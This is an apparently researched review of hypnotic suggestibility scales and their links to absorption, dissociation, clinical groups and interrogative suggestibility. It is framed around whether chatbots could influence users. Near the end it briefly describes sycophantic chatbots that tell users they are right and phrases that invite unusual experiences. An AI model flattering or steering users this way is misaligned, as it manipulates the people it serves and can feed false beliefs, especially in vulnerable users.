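Researchers measure hypnotic suggestibility by giving people a fixed series of suggestions and recording how many work. *The Sussex-Waterloo Scale of Hypnotizability (SWASH)* (Lush, Moga and colleagues, 2018) describes a session that takes about 40 minutes and can run in a lecture theatre with up to 50 people, with empty seats between them so they can move their arms. The experimenter reads out an induction that invites relaxation, counts down and repeatedly uses the word "hypnosis", then gives ten suggestions. For example, the experimenter tells people that a magnetic force is pulling their outstretched hands together, or that there is a mosquito nearby. Near the end, the experimenter tells them that they will draw a tree when they open their booklets, and that they will forget being told to. The experimenter then counts to end the hypnosis, and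 people open their booklets and answer questions about what they did and felt.

Scales like this one mix several types of suggestion. Motor suggestions describe a movement, such as a hand sinking. Challenge suggestions describe an inability and invite people to test it, for example by trying to bend an arm that has supposedly gone stiff. Perceptual suggestions describe something that isn't there, like the mosquito, or the absence of something that is. Others affect memory or set up an action for after the session. *Alteration of hypnotic experience following transcranial electrical stimulation* reports that about 80 per cent of people pass motor suggestions, 50 per cent pass challenges and 10 per cent pass cognitive suggestions.

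### The main scales

The usual standard of comparison is the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, Form C, which Weitzenhoffer and Hilgard published in 1962. A hypnotist gives it to one person at a time and scores each response as a pass or a fail. *Hypnotizability and Disordered Personality Styles in Cluster A Personality Disorders* divides its 12 items into two motor suggestions, two challenges and eight suggestions for changes in perception, memory or thought. People who pass eight or more are high responders by the cut-offs in *Neurophenomenology of near-death experience memory in hypnotic recall*. *Effect of hypnotic suggestion on cognition and craving in smokers* reports that the scale's manual gives its internal reliability, or how well the items agree with one another, as 0.85 out of a possible 1.

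The Harvard Group Scale, also from 1962, saves time by testing people in groups and letting them score themselves. It also has 12 items, but nine concern movement. Four of these are motor suggestions, such as a falling head, and five are challenges, such as locked fingers. The other three items are a hallucination, a post-hypnotic suggestion and amnesia. Because so many items are easy, the scale can fail to pick out the most responsive people. *Shared cognitive mechanisms of hypnotizability with executive functioning and information salience* gives its internal reliability as 0.80. In a Polish sample cited in *The influence of experience and modality of presentation*, scores from two sessions correlated at 0.69 on the same day and 0.58 eight weeks apart. Zech, Riegel and colleagues (2024), in *HGSHS-5:G*, say the scale takes more than an hour and question how well it represents the general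 population.

The cutoff for a high score also varies between studies. *Intimate relationships and hypnosis* starts the high group at nine on the Harvard scale, while other studies start it at seven or eight. Someone who scores eight could therefore be a high responder in one laboratory and average in another.

Finding high responders takes a long time. Researchers used to give the Harvard scale first and then test the highest and lowest scorers individually on Form C (Palfi, Moga and colleagues, 2019, *Can hypnotic suggestibility be measured online?*). A later group version of Form C reduced this to one session, but at Lush and colleagues' university it still took about 900 minutes of testing to find 10 to 12 high responders.

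The SWASH is designed to measure hypnotic suggestibility more quickly. It shortens the induction from 1,636 words to 873 and drops two suggestions that can upset people, one to have a dream and one to return to childhood. The remaining ten are two motor suggestions, two challenges involving the arm, three hallucinations, a suggestion not to see an object, amnesia, and the tree suggestion. Each participant gets one score for the number of suggestions passed, judged by outward behaviour, and another for how real the effects felt, averaged from ratings of 0 to 5.

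The 418 students passed an average of 3.7 suggestions and had an average rating of 1.7. Few were at the extremes, with 13 per cent passing one suggestion or none and 1 per cent passing nine or ten. The ratings were much more reliable than the passes, with an internal reliability of 0.83 compared with 0.53. When 66 students took the test again about two months later, the correlation with their first scores was 0.77 for ratings and 0.56 for passes.

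The Phenomenological Control Scale uses almost the same ten suggestions but leaves out hypnosis. It has no induction and presents the suggestions as a test of the ability to create experiences. Lush, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *The phenomenological control scale*, designed it this way to keep people's ideas about hypnosis from distorting the results. Instead of drawing a tree, people are supposed to press the space bar six times and forget the instruction. Researchers use only the ratings because the behavioural scores proved unreliable.

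The average score on the Phenomenological Control Scale was 1.9 out of 5 in the original study. It was 1.8 in two later samples, one of 299 German speakers (Schiltenwolf, Schreiter and Lush, 2026, *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*) and one of 261 Japanese speakers (Imaizumi and Suzuki, 2025, *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*). In all three samples, most people scored near the middle. Internal reliability ranged from 0.68 in the original study to 0.82 in the Japanese one, where scores from tests taken a month apart correlated at 0.78.

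### Does the score last?

*On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period* (Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo, 1989) followed 50 people who had taken Form A, an earlier Stanford scale, as students between 1958 and 1962 and were retested in 1970 and 1985. Scores correlated at 0.64 over the first ten years, 0.82 over the next fifteen and 0.71 over the whole period. The median change was one point on a 12-point scale, and the average did not change significantly.

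This stability is impressive and exceeds the Harvard scale's 0.58 after eight weeks, perhaps partly because Form A is given individually. With only 50 people, though, the correlations are imprecise. *Long-term and Short-term Stability of Behavioral and Subjective Indexes of Hypnotizability* (Spanos et al., 1994) found that scores on the Carleton scale were highly stable over a short interval but only moderately stable over a longer one. Stability also doesn't establish what the scales measure, since a lasting tendency to humour experimenters would produce stable scores too.

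### When behaviour and experience disagree

On the SWASH, the behavioural and experiential scores correlate at 0.70, so they usually agree, but they can still classify the same person differently. Suppose a participant passes six of the ten suggestions by outward behaviour, but only three of those responses seem to happen by themselves. In the other three, the participant brushes away the mosquito to be polite, makes only a token effort to lift the heavy arm, and draws the tree while still remembering the instruction. The pass rates in the table come from Lush and colleagues, and the last three columns are invented.

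| Suggestion | Students who pass | Passes? | Felt involuntary? | Rating (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand sinks | 72% | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Hands move together | 77% | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Mosquito | 26% | Yes | No | 1 |
| Sweet and sour tastes | 31% | No | – | 0 |
| Arm too stiff to bend | 55% | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Arm too heavy to lift | 36% | Yes | No | 1 |
| Music | 5% | No | – | 0 |
| One of three balls vanishes | 9% | No | – | 0 |
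| Amnesia | 15% | No | – | 1 |
| Draw a tree and forget why | 40% | Yes | No | 0 |
| **Total or average** | | **6** | **3** | **1.4** |

This person is a high responder on behaviour alone, because Lush and colleagues set the cut-off for roughly the top 15 per cent at five passes. The score falls to three, in the middle range, if only the involuntary responses count.

The SWASH has no direct question about whether a response felt involuntary, partly because people find that question confusing for some suggestions. Its ratings of how real each effect felt are an indirect guide. Here they average 1.4, a little below the student average. The score for the tree suggestion is the square root of the product of the urge to draw and the degree of forgetting, so an urge of 3 with no forgetting gives √(3 × 0) = 0.

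Researchers can also combine the two scores by averaging the number of passes and twice the mean rating. For this participant, the result is (6 + 2.8) / 2 = 4.4 out of 10. In their Stroop experiments, Palfi and colleagues used cut-offs of 5.35 for high responders and 2.00 for low ones, so the participant is again in the middle. A study that recruited on behaviour alone would count this person as highly suggestible, and its results might reflect politeness rather than suggestibility.

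Most people's scores would differ less than this. Using Form C, Kenneth Bowers found in 1981 that about 20 per cent of passes did not feel involuntary, so someone with six passes would typically lose about one. A later study found the opposite error as well, with about 20 per cent of failed responses feeling involuntary. For example, an arm can feel heavy without sinking far enough to pass.

The tree-drawing item is by far the worst. About 40 per cent of students drew the tree, but fewer than 5 per cent both drew it and reported strong amnesia for the instruction. Older scales that score only the action have probably been giving many people a point for simply complying.

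### Compliance, cues and the word "hypnosis"

Asking people about their experience catches some of this compliance, but they can also adjust what they report. One question in the booklet is whether the force between their hands was so strong that "it was as if your hands were real magnets", which hints at the answer the researcher wants. The psychiatrist Martin Orne called such cues demand characteristics. In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (1969), he argued that what people think about an experiment can change how they behave in it. He had once told some acquaintances to do five push-ups. Those he had first asked for a favour typically asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment asked "Where?"

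The way a study recruits people can affect their scores. *Investigating relationships between trait visual imagery and phenomenological control* tested people with aphantasia, who report having no mental images. Those who identified themselves as aphantasic scored lower on phenomenological control than aphantasic people who didn't know why they had been recruited. The first group may have thought they were supposed to score low, and people recruited as victims of "AI hypnosis" might likewise think they are supposed to score high.

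Using the word "hypnosis" can also affect how people respond, but the effect varies. In Gandhi and Oakley's experiment, it made people more responsive. Yet people score higher on the Phenomenological Control Scale (PCS), which never uses the word, than on the SWASH. In Imaizumi and Suzuki's comparison, the average rating was 1.93 on the original version of the PCS and 1.36 in a small online sample that took the SWASH. Schiltenwolf and colleagues attribute the higher scores mainly to people who would have scored near the bottom of the SWASH but score closer to the middle on the PCS. They suggest that these people may resist hypnosis because they think responding would make them look gullible, and may be more willing to try when the test is presented as measuring a skill.

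Both findings could be right, with the label encouraging some people and putting others off. But the two scales differ in more than one word, and the samples were different, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the label. In 2001, Kirsch and Braffman called hypnotizability "an inaccurate and misleading name for a very important trait", as quoted in *Phenomenological-control framing of suggestion-based interventions*.

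### Asking people to fake it

Orne devised a way to test how much of a hypnotic response the cues could explain. One experimenter secretly tells some participants, usually people who respond poorly to hypnosis, to pretend to be hypnotised. A hypnotist who doesn't know who is pretending then treats everyone the same. In *The simulation of hypnosis* (1971), Orne reports that the pretenders can fool even highly trained hypnotists.

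If the pretenders and the hypnotised people behave alike, the behaviour is not evidence of hypnosis, because the situation gave people enough information to produce it on purpose. This doesn't show that the hypnotised people were pretending, since a genuine response can also be faked. If the groups differ, guessing what the hypnotist wants can't easily explain the whole response. The difference may still come from the pretenders, though, because their task is unusual and they may overact.

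Franz, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Suggested deafness during hypnosis and simulation of hypnosis*, used a variant of this design. They recruited 24 people with high scores on the Harvard scale and 24 with low scores. Participants listened to 500 tones in each of four conditions and pressed a button when they heard a rare, higher-pitched one. In one condition, the researchers hypnotised participants and suggested that earplugs were blocking the sound. In another, participants were asked to pretend to be hypnotised and unable to hear, with a bonus of 10 to 30 euros for the three best performances. In a third, they watched a silent film and tried to remember its details. In the last, they just listened.

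High responders caught 92 per cent of the target tones when just listening, 80 per cent during the film, 30 per cent under hypnosis and 25 per cent when pretending. Less suggestible people caught 65 per cent under hypnosis and 32 per cent when pretending. The button presses can't show that hypnosis made anyone hear less, because high responders produced nearly the same result by pretending.

The participants also rated how loud the tones had been, and these ratings did differ between hypnosis and pretending. High responders rated the tones as quieter under hypnosis than in any other condition, while their ratings after pretending were close to normal. The difference could reflect a real change in experience, but it could also reflect the instructions, because the researchers had told participants to rate loudness honestly in the pretending condition. Orne's pretenders would have tried to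 fake these ratings too. Franz and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions may have created different demands, and that their interviews afterwards did not settle the matter.

The same people served as both pretenders and hypnotic subjects. About half of them, including 54 per cent of the high responders, said they had felt hypnotised while pretending. Orne's method makes this less likely because it uses people who are unresponsive to hypnosis as pretenders.

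The brain recordings help only a little. Hypnosis didn't change an early response about a tenth of a second after each tone, so the sound was still reaching the brain. A later response, which is larger when a sound matters for the task, shrank about equally under hypnosis and pretending. Simple distraction is an unlikely explanation, because the film had much less effect. "Deafness" is also the wrong word, since even high responders caught nearly a third of the targets. But the study can't rule out that people under hypnosis heard the tones normally and reported otherwise.

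Researchers can also check for biased reports by looking at what the scale fails to predict. Across four studies with 2,042 participants, *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* (2026) found that scores on the Phenomenological Control Scale predicted effects that depend on people's beliefs, but not classic visual illusions. If high scorers simply agreed with every question about strange experiences, they should have reported stronger illusions too, so indiscriminate agreement is an unlikely explanation. They could still have been more selective, giving the researcher the answers they thought were expected.

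### One ability or several?

A single total may also combine several different abilities. Erik Woody and Amanda Barnier proposed in 2008 that suggestions differ in whether they concern movement or perception and thought, and in whether they are direct or a challenge. Someone who passes four arm suggestions gets the same total as someone who passes the mosquito, taste, music and amnesia suggestions, but only the second person's score is very informative about hallucinations.

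Some of the SWASH data support the critics. On average, each behavioural item correlates at only 0.22 with the rest of the scale. The tree item combines the urge to draw with the forgetting, two responses that correlate at 0.01 and so seem unrelated. Pamela Sadler and Woody argued in 2004 that scoring such items in the old way follows tradition at the expense of science.

Defenders of a single score can point out that analyses covering many suggestions find one general factor, as Woody and Barnier accept, along with narrower ones. The items also agree much better when people rate their experience instead of just passing or failing, with the average correlation between an item and the rest of the scale rising to 0.51. Some of that rise may occur because people who give generous ratings tend to do so on every item. The general factor is probably real, but a total score is a poor guide to how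 someone will respond to a particular suggestion. Lush and colleagues recommend that researchers consider selecting participants on the items closest to the effect they want to study.

### Why a questionnaire on trust won't do

Hypnosis scales test how people respond when they are given suggestions. It would be much easier to ask chatbot users how far they trust AI, how engaged they feel or how often they experience flow (being fully caught up in an activity), but those questions don't involve a suggestion, so they don't measure how people respond to one.

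Even questions that seem much closer to hypnosis are imperfect substitutes. On the SWASH, people also rate how deeply hypnotised they felt, and this rating correlates at only 0.44 with the number of suggestions they pass. They give it straight after a hypnosis session, so answers to a general question about chatbots would probably correlate more weakly. Questionnaires on mental imagery are only weakly related to phenomenological control. Questions about flow ask about absorption, which is not the same as responding to suggestion. Lush and colleagues removed a comparison between hypnosis and absent-minded driving from their induction for this reason.

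The word "suggestibility" is also confusing because it covers more than hypnosis. *Italian adaptation of the Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale (MISS)* lists several kinds, including interrogative suggestibility, which the Gudjonsson scale measures in forensic work. A witness who gives in to leading questions won't necessarily lower an arm involuntarily in response to a hypnotic suggestion. Trust in AI is even less related to involuntary responses. It may well predict who takes a chatbot's advice, but people can take advice without being hypnotised, as they do from doctors and accountants.

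## Do absorption and dissociation show who responds most to suggestion?

Hypnosis scales take a long time to give, so researchers have looked for a questionnaire that could pick out highly suggestible people without hypnotising anyone. Absorption and dissociation are two of the traits they have studied most. People high in absorption, who might forget the room while reading a novel, should find it easy to attend to a hypnotist's words. Dissociation seems even more relevant because, in Hilgard's theory, responding to suggestion is a kind of dissociation.

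### What the questionnaires ask

The Tellegen Absorption Scale has 34 statements that people mark as true or false of themselves. One statement, quoted in *Parental loss of family members within two years of offspring birth*, describes becoming so involved in a show or play that the person forgets themselves and their surroundings. According to *Prediction of Psilocybin Response in Healthy Volunteers*, the scale also covers vivid imagery, blending of the senses, and intense involvement in art and nature.

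People taking the Dissociative Experiences Scale rate what percentage of the time they have each of 28 experiences, and their score is the average. The experiences range from ordinary ones, such as driving somewhere and not remembering part of the trip, to alarming ones, such as being in a place with no idea how one got there. One item, about getting so caught up in a film that one doesn't notice what is happening nearby, would fit just as well on the absorption scale.

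People who score high on absorption also tend to score high on dissociation. The two scores correlated at 0.49 in a sample of 456 people, most of them psychology students, as Irving, Nikolova and colleagues (2024) report in *The relationship between transliminality, hypnotic and imaginative suggestibility, and other personality traits*. Both scales also give very consistent results, with correlations of about 0.9 when the same people take them twice. If the scales predict suggestibility poorly, careless answers are unlikely to be the main reason.

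### How well they predict suggestibility

The best estimate for absorption comes from a 1996 meta-analysis by Council, Kirsch and Grant. According to Irving and colleagues, it found that absorption correlates at 0.21 with how many suggestions people pass and at 0.23 to 0.25 with how strongly they feel the effects. The individual studies that Irving and colleagues cite on dissociation found correlations between 0.08 and 0.17, most of them not statistically significant. Imaizumi and Suzuki's paper on the Japanese Phenomenological Control Scale likewise summarises the literature as showing weak or no links between hypnotic suggestibility and either personality or dissociation.

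Irving and colleagues then tested absorption and dissociation together with fantasy proneness (the tendency to spend a lot of time in vivid daydreams) and transliminality (a supposed tendency for mental material to cross easily into and out of consciousness). The transliminality questionnaire covers mystical experiences, magical thinking and unusually sharp senses, and also includes some items on absorption and fantasy.

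The researchers ran the questionnaires and the suggestibility tests as two separate studies with different lead investigators, and neither study mentioned the other. The suggestibility tests used a recorded version of the Carleton scale, with seven suggestions. People rated how strongly they felt each effect and how involuntary it seemed. Afterwards the researchers matched the records of people who had taken part in both studies. For the 127 people tested after an induction, the correlations were:

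| Trait | Suggestions passed | Strength of experience | Involuntariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Dissociation | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Fantasy proneness | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Transliminality | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The three lowest figures are not statistically significant. Dissociation has its highest correlation with involuntariness, as dissociation theories would predict, but the sample is too small for fine comparisons. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.40.

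Without an induction, the correlations were generally lower, from 0.03 to 0.19 in a group of 140. Chatbots don't normally give an induction, so these lower figures are more relevant to their users.

Combining the questionnaires hardly improved the prediction of suggestibility, because they measure much the same thing. Absorption correlated at 0.77 with transliminality and 0.71 with fantasy proneness. Once the statistical model included the best questionnaire, adding the others didn't improve the prediction significantly. No model explained more than 8 per cent of the variation in suggestibility.

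In an earlier study, from 2005, Cooper and Thalbourne found that transliminality correlated at 0.67 with a questionnaire about hypnosis-like experiences in daily life. When Irving and colleagues gave people actual suggestions, the correlation was only between 0.21 and 0.24. People who report strange experiences on one questionnaire tend to report them on another, but their answers are much weaker predictors of whether their arm will feel heavy when someone suggests it.

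Related traits predict suggestibility no better. People with "thin boundaries" report that their thoughts, feelings, dreams and waking life run together. In the studies that Irving and colleagues review, this trait correlates with suggestibility at about 0.16 to 0.20. In 2014, Cardeña and Terhune measured people's experience of suggestions separately from their behaviour. Thin boundaries correlated at 0.25 with experience but only 0.13 with behaviour, and the correlation with behaviour was not statistically significant.

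Imaizumi and Suzuki found a correlation of 0.22 between phenomenological control and positive schizotypy (mild forms of odd beliefs and perceptions). But participants answered both sets of questions in the same online survey, which can inflate a correlation.

### The context effect

Council, Kirsch and Hafner (1986) found that absorption was related to hypnotic suggestibility only when people filled in the absorption questionnaire as part of a hypnosis session. Their explanation, as Parris and Dienes (2013) describe it, was that the questionnaire changed what people expected of themselves. Someone who has just ticked a dozen statements about losing themselves in music and films, and then hears that hypnosis is about to begin, may well conclude that they will be good at it, and that expectation could help produce the response.

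The later meta-analysis supports the basic finding. When researchers measured absorption separately from hypnosis, it correlated at only 0.12 with behaviour and 0.09 with experience. About half or more of the usual correlation therefore seems to depend on the setting.

The expectancy explanation is less certain. *Contextual influences on the relationship between absorption and hypnotic ability* repeated the comparison with 88 students and found the context effect for absorption but not for dissociation. This result fits the explanation poorly, because questions about memory gaps and lost time should remind people of hypnosis at least as much as questions about plays do. Perhaps people see getting lost in a play as a talent that would help them in hypnosis, but see memory gaps as a problem. The study could also have missed a small effect because it had so few students.

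The correlation between absorption and hypnotic suggestibility can vary even between settings that have nothing to do with hypnosis. In *Absorption, hypnotizability and context*, Barnier and McConkey (1999) gave some people the absorption scale alongside other questionnaires on imagery and imagination, and gave it to others by itself at the start of an ordinary class. The correlation was 0.24 in the first setting and 0.09 in the second. Only the first was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two differ. Expectations about hypnosis are not an obvious explanation for any difference, since neither was a hypnosis setting. Barnier and McConkey think the setting affects how people express the trait, so that someone who has been thinking about their imagination answers differently from someone waiting for a class to start.

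Irving and colleagues measured absorption and suggestibility in separate contexts and still found correlations of 0.16 to 0.20 between them. These are higher than the meta-analysis's estimates, but their margins of error include those estimates. Fantasy proneness may be more strongly related to suggestibility than absorption is. The two correlated at about 0.3 in a 1992 study by Silva and Kirsch that also avoided context effects.

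*The High-Risk Model of Threat Perception* (Wickramasekera, 2025) still calls absorption and suggestibility "closely related" and groups them with alexithymia, difficulty in putting feelings into words. That description is hard to reconcile with the correlation of about 0.1 found when the two are measured separately.

Studies of chatbot users could easily have the same problem. If researchers ask people how absorbed they get and test their suggestibility in the same session, absorption will probably seem to predict suggestibility better than it does.

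### What a correlation of 0.25 is worth

Suppose the correlation between absorption and suggestibility is 0.25, at the top of the meta-analytic range, and both traits are normally distributed. To find high responders, defined as the top 12 per cent on suggestibility, a researcher invites the top 12 per cent on absorption.

A person needs to be 1.175 standard deviations above the mean to be in the top 12 per cent, and the average member of that group is about 1.67 above it. Someone with that level of absorption has an expected suggestibility of

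0.25 × 1.67 = 0.42

standard deviations above the mean. Individuals vary around this figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.25²) = 0.97. To be a high responder, the person therefore has to exceed the expected score by

(1.175 − 0.42) / 0.97 = 0.78

of these smaller standard deviations, and about 22 per cent of people do. This shortcut treats everyone in the group as average, but the exact calculation gives the same answer.

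Among 1,000 people, the result looks like this:

| | High responders | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 12% on absorption | 26 | 94 | 120 |
| Everyone else | 94 | 786 | 880 |
| **Total** | **120** | **880** | **1,000** |

If the traits were unrelated, about 14 people would be in the top group on both. With the questionnaire, the number is 26, which could be useful to a researcher who has to test hundreds of volunteers anyway. But the other 94 of the 120 people it selects are not high responders, and it misses 94 of the 120 high responders. With a correlation of 0.12, the figure from studies that kept the measurements apart, only about 16 per cent of the selected group would be high responders.

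Absorption is therefore a poor screening test for suggestibility. Even if suggestion turned out to be the problem, a chatbot company that warned only its most easily absorbed users would mostly be warning people who aren't highly suggestible.

### Different kinds of high responder

A trait that correlates weakly with suggestibility across everyone could still correlate more strongly within a subgroup. If some people respond strongly to suggestion because they dissociate and others because they imagine things vividly, each trait would matter a lot in one group and very little in the other, and neither would predict suggestibility well overall.

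The idea of an imaginative type goes back to the early 1980s, when Sheryl Wilson and Theodore Barber interviewed 27 women who were excellent hypnotic subjects and found that nearly all had had rich fantasy lives since childhood. Deirdre Barrett later divided very responsive people into "fantasizers", who resembled these women, and "dissociaters", who were more prone to forgetting. However, interviews with people chosen for their responsiveness tend to make such patterns look very clear. The correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 in questionnaire studies suggest that many high responders are not especially prone to fantasy.

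Some evidence for a dissociative type comes from experiments. *Doing Better by Getting Worse* selected 12 high responders from more than 600 people and split them by their scores on the Dissociative Experiences Scale, eight below the cut-off and four above. Everyone had to produce random numbers, which people do badly because they avoid repeating the number they just said. When a suggestion to forget their previous answers took effect after hypnosis, the high responders high in dissociation repeated numbers about as often as a truly random source would. Those low in dissociation kept avoiding repeats, as did eight people low in suggestibility.

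So two groups with similar suggestibility scores reacted differently to the same suggestion. But one group had only four members, and the cut-off of 20 for high dissociation is debatable, since the mostly student participants in the study by Irving and colleagues averaged 22.

Irving and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Acunzo, Cardeña and Terhune, in which unusual experiences were more common among highly suggestible people who were also highly dissociative. If this holds up, a study of strange experiences with chatbots should ideally examine both traits together, since a person could be high in only one. Subtypes are plausible, but the groups are too small to show how many high responders belong to each, or whether the types are separate at all.

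### Raised suggestibility in some disorders

Dissociation and suggestibility are much more strongly linked in patients than in students. In *Hypnotic suggestibility in dissociative and related disorders*, Wieder, Brown and colleagues (2022) combined 20 comparisons of patients with control groups and reported the differences as Hedges's g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| Group | Comparisons | g |
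|---|---|---|
| Dissociative disorders | 8 | 1.25 |
| Trauma- and stressor-related disorders | 3 | 1.17 |
| Functional neurological disorder | 9 | 0.66 |
| All groups | 20 | 0.92 |

Dissociative disorders involve severe disruptions of memory, identity or the sense of self. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a gap of 1.25 standard deviations means that the average patient is more suggestible than about 89 per cent of the comparison group. About half of patients would therefore score as high as the top 12 per cent of controls. A diagnosis is thus a far better guide to suggestibility than a high absorption score.

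People with functional neurological disorder have symptoms, such as seizures or weakness, that resemble those of neurological disease but aren't adequately explained by it. By the same calculation, about 30 per cent of these patients would reach the level of the top 12 per cent of controls.

The figure for trauma-related disorders is unreliable because it comes from three studies, one of which had an extreme result. Without that study, g falls from 1.17 to 0.56. The overall figure is probably too high as well, because small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature. Correcting for this lowers the overall g from 0.92 to 0.57.

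Other weaknesses are harder to correct for. Only three of the 20 comparisons used control groups with similar demographics to the patients, and none adjusted the scores for compliance, though patients eager to cooperate with a doctor might pass some suggestions out of politeness. Experimenter bias is an unlikely explanation for the differences, because studies in which the experimenters didn't know who was a patient found differences at least as large as the rest. The two studies that met nearly all the quality criteria had a combined g of 0.68.

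High suggestibility is not a general feature of mental illness. Wieder and colleagues cite studies that found normal or low scores in people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder, although a few results conflict with this. Depersonalisation-derealisation disorder, in which people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings, may be an exception among the dissociative disorders, because a 2022 study found no sign of raised suggestibility in people who have it.

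This exception may explain why the everyday questionnaires do so badly. Some researchers distinguish detachment, such as feeling unreal, from compartmentalisation, in which part of the mind seems to work independently, as when someone can't recall a memory that still affects them. Responses to suggestion look more like compartmentalisation. The Dissociative Experiences Scale averages both kinds with ordinary daydreaming, so a student could get a fairly high score without ever having experienced compartmentalisation. Functional neurological disorder is a problem for this account, because researchers usually class it as compartmentalisation too, yet its patients are less suggestible than those with dissociative disorders. Wieder and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that suggestibility rises with the severity of dissociation.

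None of these comparisons shows whether high suggestibility or the dissociative disorder comes first. High suggestibility might make people more vulnerable to dissociative disorders after trauma, suggestion from therapists and others might help create the symptoms, or the disorder might make people more suggestible. Studies that follow people from before they become ill would help separate these possibilities.

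### Expectations, attitude and age

People's expectations of a specific suggestion can predict their response better than absorption does. In a 2009 study by Leonard Milling, expectations explained 25 per cent of the variation in responses to a suggestion of pain relief. A correlation of 0.25 between absorption and response would explain about 6 per cent. Nicholas Spanos and others found in 1993 that people responded more when they took an active approach to suggestions instead of waiting for something to happen, and that expectations didn't fully account for this. Both findings make it harder to treat susceptibility as a fixed trait, since a person can expect a lot from one source and nothing from another.

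Age is a weaker guide among adults. A 1973 study by Arlene Morgan and Hilgard found that suggestibility peaks in late childhood and then declines gradually. But the 25-year follow-up of Stanford students found no significant average change between college and middle age.

### Does hypnotic suggestibility predict other kinds of influence?

A measure of hypnotic suggestibility would be of little use for understanding chatbots if it predicted only responses to hypnosis. The obvious place to look for a wider effect is hypnotic treatment, where therapists give deliberate suggestions to willing patients. *Hypnotic suggestibility as a moderator of treatment response* (Siewert, Brinkhaus and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.24 between suggestibility and clinical outcome. Suggestibility therefore accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in how well patients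 do (0.24 squared is about 0.06).

Their own trial assigned people with mild to moderate depression to group hypnosis, muscle relaxation or a waiting list, and found that suggestibility didn't predict who improved. But only 24 patients in the hypnosis group had complete data, which gave the study about a 21 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24. Detecting one that size reliably would have taken 134 patients, so the trial does little to change the earlier estimate.

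According to *Placebo responsiveness and hypnotic suggestibility*, several studies have found that more suggestible people respond more to placebos, but others have not replicated this. Differences in participants' expectations may partly explain the conflict. *A systematic review of personality-related factors associated with autonomy-connectedness* describes one study in which patients with functional neurological disorder had raised hypnotic suggestibility and another in which they responded to a placebo no more than healthy people did. In this disorder, then, higher suggestibility may not come with a stronger placebo response.

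Suggestibility may be more relevant to the nocebo response, in which people feel worse because they expect to. *Trait responsiveness to verbal suggestions predicts nocebo responding*, a meta-analysis by Stein, Heller and colleagues, found a positive link between the two. In the four studies of phenomenological control described earlier, scores also predicted experiences that depend on people's beliefs. Because these effects can occur without a hypnotist, they are the most encouraging evidence for a connection with chatbots.

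Being misled about facts is a different kind of suggestibility, called interrogative suggestibility. The standard test for it, devised by the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson, begins with a short story. The examiner asks questions about the story, many of which assume things that weren't in it, then firmly tells the person that they have made mistakes and asks the questions again. The score counts how often the person goes along with a misleading question and how often they change an answer under pressure.

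*Revisiting the domain of suggestion* (Stein, Faerman and colleagues, 2025) combined 55 correlations from 18 studies to compare the suggestibility measured by Gudjonsson's test with the kind measured by hypnosis scales. Scales that give open suggestions, such as "your arm is stiff", correlated with one another at 0.62, whether or not they included hypnosis. Different versions of Gudjonsson's test correlated at 0.86. The two kinds of scale correlated with each other at only 0.07.

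That near-zero figure comes from only three studies with 282 people in total, but their results were very consistent. By the same arithmetic as before, the 0.62 correlation implies that about 43 per cent of people in the top 12 per cent on one open-suggestion scale would also be in the top 12 per cent on another. Giving people actual suggestions is therefore about twice as good at finding high responders as asking about absorption, though it still misses more than half of them.

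Interrogative suggestibility is the kind that predicts false memories, false confessions and distorted eyewitness testimony. It is largely a matter of compliance, which is only weakly related to how people respond to open suggestions. Conformity, in which people change an answer to match everyone else's, is probably also largely compliance, since people can do it without feeling anything happen by itself.

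A chatbot can exert both kinds of influence in a single reply. "You can feel the pattern coming together" invites an experience, and a hypnosis scale might help predict who has it. The same scale would be almost no help in predicting who agrees with a leading question such as "You've always known this, haven't you?" Gudjonsson's test may not predict that well either, because its examiner pressures people partly by insisting that they are wrong, while sycophantic chatbots usually tell people that they are right.

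The two kinds of suggestibility are also high in different groups of patients. Stein and colleagues note that people with dissociative disorders are unusually responsive to open suggestions but score normally on interrogative tests. People with psychosis show the reverse pattern. If the chatbot users most at risk of false beliefs are those prone to psychosis, researchers using a hypnosis scale could easily miss them.

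## Can a machine hypnotise someone who has agreed to it?

Researchers have been testing for decades whether hypnosis requires a human hypnotist in the room, first with tape recordings and later with computers and phone apps. If it did, chatbots couldn't hypnotise even the most suggestible users. The participants had agreed to be hypnotised and expected it, so these studies test the easiest case for a machine.

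### Does the hypnotist have to be there?

Recorded suggestions work about as well as live ones. Palfi and colleagues cite three comparisons, the oldest from 1964, in which people had similar suggestibility scores whether they listened to a recording or an experimenter.

Palfi and colleagues then tested whether an experimenter needs to be present. They invited about 600 psychology students who had already taken the SWASH in a group to take it again, and 71 provided usable data. All 71 heard a 28-minute recording of the induction and suggestions, 26 in a small laboratory room with an experimenter present and 45 alone at home.

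| | Experimenter present | Alone at home |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions passed (out of 10) | 3.92 | 3.53 |
| Strength of experience (rescaled to 0–10) | 2.96 | 2.72 |
| Combined score (0–10) | 3.44 | 3.13 |
| How deeply hypnotised people felt | 2.15 | 1.73 |
| Correlation with combined score on first test | 0.62 | 0.74 |

People at home passed 0.39 fewer suggestions on average than people in the laboratory, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.36 fewer to 0.58 more. A meta-analysis that Palfi and colleagues cite found that an induction adds 1.46 points out of ten. Being alone therefore probably lowers scores much less than skipping the induction does, although the study was too small to rule out a reduction almost as large. The researchers assigned students to the two settings at random, but far fewer agreed to come to the laboratory than to take part at home, so the laboratory group may have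 been keener on hypnosis and the gap may overstate the effect of being alone.

Rapport with an experimenter in the room can make people more responsive, but experimenters can also bias responses, and they never read a script in exactly the same way twice. A recording eliminates this variation in delivery.

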